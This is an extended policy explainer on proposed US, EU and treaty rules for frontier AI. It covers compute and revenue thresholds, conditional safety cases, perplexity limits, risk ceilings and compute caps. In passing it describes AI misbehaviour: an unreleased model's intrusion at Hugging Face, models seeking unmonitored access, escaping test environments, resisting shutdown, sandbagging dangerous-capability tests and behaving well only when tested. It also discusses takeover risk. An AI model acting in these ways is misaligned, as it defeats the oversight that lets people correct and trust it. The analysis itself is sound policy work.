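The legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to enact these recommendations. Moses explains that a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent. Wiblin reports that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

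### The federal bills

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, developers of frontier models would publish information about those models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

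The bill resembles the state laws up to that point. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the secretary of commerce could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that didn't comply could face civil or criminal penalties. A new under secretary for AI security would license the independent assessors.

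The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from June, suggests how strict the routine checks might be, though the sponsors may have changed the details since. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give the auditor full access to records, staff and systems. The civil penalty was up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could have cost $365 million. A large company would find that much harder to ignore than California's $1 million.

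Anthropic has circulated its own bill, the AEGIS Act, which Politico revealed in October. It builds on a framework the company published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review each company regularly and report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill to the department within 72 hours.

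The bill would give the department only a narrow power to stop a model. The department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, DC, and the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No known incident has caused harm on this scale. A judge could act before any harm occurred, but after the Hugging Face intrusion it would have been hard to argue that $1 billion in damage was imminent.

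On 12 June 2026, export-control restrictions imposed without a judge led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models, and the government did not lift the restrictions until 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The AEGIS Act would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, which would seem to rule out a repeat. Involving a judge would offer some protection against a government that wanted to punish a particular company, but it would also cause delay, and even a few days could matter in a fast-moving cyberattack.

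CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The draft does seem weaker on the power to stop a model.

Senate majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have worked with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a third proposal. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would be a substantive standard, since a company that described its precautions honestly could still fail if they were inadequate. Courts apply similar tests in negligence cases, but judges often look to an industry's usual practice to decide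 what is reasonable, so the standard could be too low if every developer took too few precautions.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model or its development | On what grounds | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Overrides state laws on how developers build models, for three years |
| AEGIS Act | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Overrides some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
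| Senate draft | Federal government | Unsafe model | Overrides state AI laws |

The Senate entries come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and negotiators may have changed the terms since September. Early that month the senators seemed close to introducing a bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*), but by 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Tam notes that no federal proposal had become law by late November.

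A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would only require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a much broader bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, and Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on new data centres.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

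All three main proposals would pre-empt state law, meaning federal rules would override state rules on the same subject. Saxena reports that Trahan's office has said the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws on consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The June draft would also have let states keep holding companies liable for harm from deployed systems, according to the American Action Forum.

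The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, an executive order in December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and the Justice Department then set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress has been reluctant to help. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to the Cato Institute.

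The main argument for pre-emption is that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned in December that states could define AI products differently and that the cost would fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal AI law is worth having only if it replaces the differing state rules.

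That argument is stronger for rules on chatbots or age verification than for rules on frontier safety. California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and their main duties don't apply to small businesses. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to file similar reports in three states. The burden would be heavier if dozens of states adopted conflicting audit rules, but they haven't yet.

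Opponents worry that Congress would remove state laws and then fail to keep up. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said in the same debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it pre-empted so much. In September, ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and for mandatory safety standards set by government rather than the companies. Under such a minimum, companies would still face some variation between states, but a weak federal law couldn't lower the protections states had already enacted.

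The midterm elections in November made pre-emption less likely. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Wiblin writes that pre-emption is "basically off the table" until the old Congress ends in early January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

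The new Congress will still struggle to pass a strict law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the veto threat because it favours light regulation. Wiblin fears that a bill weak enough to avoid a veto might not be very useful, and suggests starting with popular measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

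### Which models and companies the rules should cover

Each of these laws needs a threshold for when it applies, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the most disputed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP. The United States Studies Centre counted only three models that met California's compute and revenue tests when it analysed SB 53, but Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Together, the two forecasts suggest that raising the threshold tenfold delays the growth in numbers by only about two years.

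These forecasts are for the number of models, and one developer may train many. A company with ten models above the threshold needs a report for each, but it can use one safety plan and one team. A regulator's workload also grows more slowly than the number of models if most of them come from companies it already supervises.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover startups. Training costs support his objection. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with its V3 model, 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million chip-hours, or about $16 million at the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek used in its own cost estimate. Salaries and failed experiments add to the cost, but a well-funded startup could afford it. The EU's fines can also be harsher for small companies. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 million, the €15 million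 maximum is three-quarters of that turnover.

Most startups, however, adapt existing models instead of training large ones from scratch. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A startup that does train a large model can try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. So Sacks is right that the threshold will cover some small companies, but it will cover many fewer than use AI.

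Revenue is a poor guide to danger. The $500 million revenue threshold in the June draft would cover firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train the most capable model in the world and remain exempt. Anthropic's alternative test, $1 billion a year in research spending, would cover that laboratory. Neither test would cover a small company with a dangerous specialised model, a gap Newsom also objected to in SB 1047.

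Another option is to regulate mainly the company rather than the model. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends this because a trigger based on a model's characteristics may quickly become outdated, and because US regulators already supervise whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change fast. A regulator could then examine a company's internal models and security without first deciding whether each model met such a trigger.

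Legislators who want to keep a compute trigger could tie it to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that run would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a number a regulator could plan for. But developers would need to know how much compute their rivals' largest runs used, and companies often keep that secret. Older models would also drop out of the rule as the largest run grew, though they would be no less dangerous than before.

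## Making further development conditional on proof of safety

The EU and US state laws let a developer train and release a model without anyone's approval. A conditional rule would instead bar the developer from passing some agreed point, such as the start of a larger training run, until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. If the evidence was unclear, development would stop.

### The parts of a conditional rule

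Legislators writing such a rule must decide how to measure a model's capability or danger, at what level the developer must stop, what evidence it needs to continue, who judges that evidence, and what happens if the judge rejects it. Suppose a law measured skill at hacking and made developers stop once a model could break into a bank's network without human help. The developer could not train a stronger model until a licensed security firm, acting as judge, had spent a month trying to steal the existing one and failed. A developer that went ahead without passing this test would be fined a tenth of its annual revenue.

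In many proposals, the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI Futures Project expects a convincing safety case to include the company's plans in case a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or staff catch a model trying to gain unmonitored access to its data centre. The company would also have to show that its managers would follow those plans.

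Aviation and nuclear power already work this way, and in both industries the applicant has to produce the evidence of safety. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license a reactor before its owner can run it.

AI is harder to license than aircraft or nuclear reactors for two reasons. First, engineers know in detail how wings and cooling systems fail, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only after building it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. Second, a reactor without fuel is harmless, so its regulator can wait until the owner wants to switch it on, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's unreleased model did at Hugging Face. The stopping point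 for AI therefore has to come earlier, before the company trains the model or uses it internally.

The rule also has to settle what happens if whoever judges safety is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework built around a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The framework would restrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them. A law that barred release until CAISI finished would solve that problem, but it would let a government halt AI development by not hiring enough examiners.

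### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic conditional rule before Congress. According to Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), their bill would create a federal Department of AI, ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and suspend advanced AI development until safety requirements existed. Penalties would include prison terms and breaking up companies.

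A developer could resume advanced work under the suspension once the government had written its requirements and the developer had met them. The ban on building superintelligence is permanent, and no evidence would entitle a developer to an exception. Starting with a suspension gives companies a strong reason to help the government finish the requirements, but it also gives anyone who wants AI development to stop altogether a reason to prevent the government from finishing them.

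Much depends on how the law defines what it forbids. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's description, "AI too powerful for humans to control". That is clear enough as a political aim, but US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it prohibits. A workable offence would therefore need a stand-in that the developer could check in advance, such as training compute or the previous model's test scores. Each stand-in would ban some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

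Criminal penalties for AI developers have been proposed before. In *RTFB*, thezvi reviewed a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that combined civil and criminal liability with emergency powers for the government. Prison terms address a weakness of fines, which a company can treat as a cost of doing business.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in November

Two months after the bill, people at the two leading US developers published their own versions of a conditional rule. The first came on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He asks developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning that a model writes out before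 it answers. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with an OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want a limit on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. They give no numbers, don't specify who would judge the safeguards and don't propose a law.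 Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more definite about enforcement. It proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The new authority would inspect the most capable AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The post also suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly rate at which frontier capability grows.

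Dario Amodei, also writing on 30 November, called for a law. He had argued in June that transparency rules and export controls were "not enough", and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His November essay, which he calls "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", would also tie the pace of development to progress on safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. InfoCom gives no figures for these limits. Government bodies or licensed third parties would run the tests.

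Amodei would let states pass stricter rules, and he opposes any protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. Keeping companies liable makes the tests more useful, because a company that gained immunity by passing them would have little reason to fix a danger the tests had missed.

| Proposal | Where development stops | What lets it continue | Who judges | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Advanced AI; superintelligence | Federal requirements; nothing, for superintelligence | Federal government | Law |
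| Pachocki | A limit based on perplexity and other measures, still open | A milestone in monitoring, still open | Still open | Commitment by developers |
| Altman and Brockman | A series of capability thresholds, still open | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitoring | Still open | Shared standards |
| Amodei | Capabilities above certain limits | Matching improvement in safeguards | Government bodies or licensed testers | Law |

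Anthropic's delay in training its next model resembles a conditional rule, except that Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January.

Turning the idea into law may take a while. Anthropic's own draft bill, which would let a court block a model, left out pacing. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said ideas such as pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. The politics are also difficult. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside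 his company, and Casar replied to the essay by calling again for a ban.

The disagreement between Amodei and those who want a halt may be smaller than it appears. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But if nobody can produce the evidence his law would require, the law would pause development until somebody can. He expects developers to be able to build AI safely, so he expects the pause to be short or never to happen. Someone who thinks alignment is decades from a solution could support the same law and expect it to work as a ban.

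### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki's proposal depends on whether perplexity can serve as a common measure. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

Take a text of three tokens, and suppose the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. The cube root is 1/4, which is the model's typical probability for a correct token. Perplexity is the inverse of that, so here it is 4, and the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of this number:

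log-perplexity = −(ln 1/2 + ln 1/4 + ln 1/8) / 3 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower scores are better.

OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code that it had excluded from their training. The third column below converts the models' scores to typical probabilities, assuming they use natural logarithms.

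| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but "transformative" |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT and a model that solves open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This unpredictability is a reason to pause development and assess models' abilities before the score reaches 0.70, but it also makes any particular limit a guess.

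Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because a better training method would still show up in the perplexity score, whereas algorithmic progress gradually loosens a compute limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a comment in which a METR employee, speaking for himself, makes this argument. A developer can also watch the score fall during training and stop at the limit, which it can't do with an ability that nobody has thought to test.

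Comparing models from different companies is harder, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a logarithm of −80, but one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 80. The first model's log-perplexity is 80/100, or 0.80, and the second's is 80/80, or 1.00. By these scores, the second model looks no better than GPT-3.5, although both models predict the passage equally well. OpenAI's own series may have this problem, since thezvi reports a concern that the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without correcting for it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a product of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data to measure with.

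Regulators could fix the token problem by dividing by the number of characters instead. Choosing the text is harder. A model trained mostly on code will do well on OpenAI's code and less well on novels. In an OpenAI footnote, Pachocki warns that the code scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are a poor guide to their general capabilities because of what they were trained on. A public body could make scores comparable by testing every company's models on a secret and varied collection of texts. But a company close to the limit could still train on less of the kinds of text the collection favoured, which would make its score worse without weakening its model as much.

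The most serious gap is that perplexity measures only pre-training. In post-training, developers have taught models to reason at length before answering, which greatly improves the answers but not the perplexity score. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score nearly the same. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have barely restrained OpenAI during those years, while its models became far more capable. Pachocki acknowledges this and proposes using perplexity alongside other measurements, but those would have to cover most of what happens after pre-training.

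Some text is unpredictable, so even the best possible model would score above 0, and nobody knows by how much. Pachocki expects that near this minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. If so, lowering the limit in equal steps would become more dangerous as development went on.

Perplexity fits Altman and Brockman's first principle even less well. A limit that compares AI with people needs a scale that applies to both, and a person's skill at predicting the next token is weak evidence of whether they can supervise an AI.

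### A ceiling on the risk itself

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather limit the danger directly. Several independent assessors with an employee's level of access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates for each company and require the average to stay below a ceiling. A company above the ceiling could slow down, withdraw a misaligned model, or pay for better monitoring.

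The group's example uses a ceiling of roughly 1% per month for each of three companies. It assumes that at full speed, about a year and a half would pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. If all three companies run at the ceiling for 17 months, they accumulate 51 company-months of risk. The chance of getting through one of these safely is 0.99, so the chance of a takeover in at least one of them is:

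1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 0.40

This matches the total of around 40% that the group gives. Over a full 18 months it would be 42%.

The total risk also depends on whether the companies' risks are independent and how long the transition lasts, which a monthly ceiling doesn't take into account. The formula treats the three companies' risks as independent. If their methods were so similar that they would all fail together or not at all, the total over 17 months would be only about 16%. The length of the transition matters more. At full speed it would last a year and a half, but the rule is meant to slow it down. If it took 30 months with every company still at the ceiling, the total risk would be about 60%. Keeping it at 40% would require a ceiling of less than 0.6% per month. Such a law should therefore limit the total risk as well as the monthly rate.

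Even the lower figures would be unacceptable in other industries. The group compares this with aviation, where the FAA allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. There are about 730 hours in a month, so 1% per month is about one in 73,000 per hour, or almost 14,000 times the aviation limit. An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, while the failure the group has in mind would permanently disempower humanity and might kill everyone.

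The group gives three reasons for accepting such a number. First, it puts the risk of takeover at 75% if companies proceed at full speed, equivalent to about 2.5% per company per month. Second, it assumes that the United States acts alone and wants to stay ahead of China, so it sets the target at what one country could achieve. If China adopted similar rules, the US could lower the ceiling. Third, it thinks even 1% may be very hard to reach when capabilities are changing so quickly. The group offers all of these figures as examples and says it is highly uncertain.

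Someone who rejects the 75% estimate has little reason to accept the 40%. If the full-speed risk is really 5%, each company would run a risk of about 0.1% per month, a tenth of the ceiling, and the rule would restrain nobody. Sceptics would lose little from such a law, as long as the assessors agreed with them. People who believe the 75% estimate may conclude that a 40% chance of losing control of the future is a reason for a ban.

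### Estimates, gaming and discretion

Nobody has yet shown that assessors can estimate these risks. AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing risk report, based on information from the companies, contains no numerical estimates. Experience would not reliably show which assessors were right. If the true risk of a takeover is 1% per company per month, there is a 60% chance that 51 company-months pass without one. That chance is 95% if the monthly risk is 0.1%, and still 21% if the risk is 3%. A safe record would make the lower estimates more plausible, but it could not rule out the higher ones, and after a takeover it would be too late to correct them.

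The group favours separate ceilings for different levels of harm, and estimates of smaller accidents would be easier to check. For example, an assessor who forecasts how often agents will escape their test environments can learn from several wrong forecasts a year. Skill at forecasting escapes might not carry over to forecasting a takeover, but it would be some evidence of that ability.

The risk that assessors estimate also needs a precise definition. AI Futures Project suggests defining it by early signs of a takeover, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, because governments might be unable to act by the time later signs appeared. But early signs are harder to agree on. A company could argue that a model that had resisted shutdown for an hour had not really taken control.

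Companies can make themselves look safer than they are. thezvi thinks a determined company could probably game any risk report that legislators specify. In his account, Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and another that it actually uses. Embedded evaluators could catch such differences, but he writes that the companies have not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. A company could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of deception.

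Misbehaviour by the model itself may be harder to detect. Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognising when someone is testing or training them, and current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every evaluation, even if its developer acted in good faith. This supports his choice of monitoring as the first condition, because the other test results are hard to trust without reliable monitoring.

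Some critics worry more about who judges safety. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects in Freedom Bunker that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Whoever appoints the safety assessors can decide the result without telling any of them what to say. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so the company must stop. If the government replaces the third assessor with one who estimates 1%, the average falls to about 0.5% and the company may continue.

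AI Futures Project would give each assessor the same weight for every company, which would make it harder to single out one company. Publishing the estimates and appointing assessors for fixed terms would also help. But the group concedes that bias in a risk assessment is much harder to prove than cheating on a compute limit. A court appeal might stop an assessor with an obvious grudge, but it would be less useful in an honest dispute over whether the risk was 0.8% or 1.2%, because the judge would be no better able to tell than the assessors.

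## Caps on training compute in treaty proposals

A cap on training compute requires much less judgement than a ceiling on risk. Inspectors count operations, and a run above the cap is illegal even if its developer believes it is safe. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several agreements based on such a cap since 2023, but no government has adopted one. The proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and their supporters disagree about whether an international laboratory should be allowed to exceed them.

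### The 2023 draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out a complete treaty of fourteen articles, partly modelled on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Governments that joined would prohibit AI systems, including military ones, trained with more than 10^24 FLOP (the "Moratorium Threshold"). From 10^21 FLOP (the "Danger Threshold") up to that limit, developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence even if they were built with less than 10^24 FLOP.

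The prohibition covers possession and use as well as development, with no exception for existing models. DeepSeek-V3, whose parameters anyone can download, is over the limit. If the treaty came into force, anyone with a copy in a member country would have to delete it, and it is hard to see how a government could check.

The treaty would commit governments to negotiate in good faith to create an enforcement agency, but would not create one itself. The agency would verify compliance, study how to control very powerful AI, and adjust both thresholds. It could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Governments would also meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. If the negotiations failed, those meetings would be the main way to update the thresholds, and verification would depend largely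 on governments' reports of their own chips.

The treaty takes effect once two countries ratify it, and any member can leave with six months' notice. The United States and China could therefore start without waiting for everyone else, but two countries with no AI industry could also bring the treaty into force without affecting any frontier models.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues chose the same figure of 10^24 FLOP two years later, but their draft lets people keep using the models they already have. It also explains in much more detail how inspectors would apply the figure.

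Article II of the MIRI draft sets out how to count training operations. A developer calculates both the actual number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and the higher figure applies, so someone who trains in 8-bit arithmetic can't count each operation as half. The 2023 draft counts 32-bit operations and doesn't explain how to convert between formats, although developers now do most training arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Article II also presumes that any unauthorised run over the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so other governments don't have to prove what the developer intended.

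Article IV caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and post-training at 10^23 FLOP. Post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public parameters. They consider it impossible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop large modifications.

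The post-training limit is less strict than it sounds. DeepSeek's post-training of its V3 model took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, if the chips worked as efficiently as in pre-training, and the limit would allow sixteen times as much. Article IV also applies the limit to each run and does not specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be within the limit but would total almost 10^24. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but that would depend on their judgement rather than on the numerical limit.

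Under the proposed treaty, every training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site. An inspector from either country could therefore block a run in the other. Before starting a run, the developer must hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data, and estimate the total compute. The inspectors must also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, which is meant to keep out newly invented methods. The treaty's technical body can demand copies of the model during training.

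*Article IV*, a version on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, is easier on applicants because a developer may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend its deadline as often as it likes. Under this version, exceptions to the cap require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's Executive Council. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can grant exceptions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The difference could be important if the council grew. On a council of nine, six members could grant an exception under the two-thirds rule even if both the United States and China objected.

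Article III determines who may change the thresholds. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the Executive Council must approve the change. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto. A deadlock leaves the thresholds where they are, but a fixed cap becomes weaker every year as training methods improve, so a country that wanted looser limits could get them by vetoing every reduction.

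### Why MIRI put the cap below existing models

MIRI estimates that a training run at the 10^24 FLOP cap would cost only about a million dollars. The cap is one hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold at which California's duties for AI developers begin.

The main reason is that, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states, "nobody knows" how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could automate AI research. Researchers have scaling laws, formulas that use the amount of training compute to predict how well a model will predict text. But researchers can't tell from a text-prediction score what the model can do, as Pachocki's figures for OpenAI's models also show, and the formulas assume that training methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff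 at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

MIRI's comparison to driving near a cliff in fog is persuasive if braking would do much less harm than going over the cliff. MIRI acknowledges that a cap set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", so someone who doubts that the danger is close could accept everything MIRI says about the uncertainty and still prefer a higher cap.

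MIRI also expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect, and wanted a margin for improvements in method during that time. It also wanted to stop before anyone had trained a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, Scher and colleagues point out, governments have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which requires more invasive rules. Their draft therefore assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave in use, and MIRI believed this was true of the frontier models of the time. The Hugging Face intrusion did too little damage to refute this assumption but casts some doubt on it, and the draft would not stop a company from running the model that carried out the intrusion.

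Even this low cap might be too high. MIRI calls it a "gamble" to assume that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods and data that existed before the agreement. Secret research might also make 10^22 FLOP enough, and runs below that level need no approval.

Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties as precedents for limits below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. In 1974 the two countries also agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. These examples show that governments will sometimes accept limits that hurt them. They are weaker evidence that training compute, measured in FLOP, is the right thing to limit, because the amount of computation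 used to train a model only suggests how dangerous it might be, while kilotons measure the force of an explosion directly.

The safe level of training compute could also be too low for anyone to enforce. A reader of the MIRI post suggested that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day, and the reader thought a plan should avoid having to police anything so small. MIRI accepts that a run on 100,000 chips is easier to spot than one on 1,000, but it gave this little weight when choosing its cap.

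### How the proposed caps compare

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four specify limits. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish strict limits, above which an activity is illegal, from regulated limits, above which it needs a licence or monitoring.

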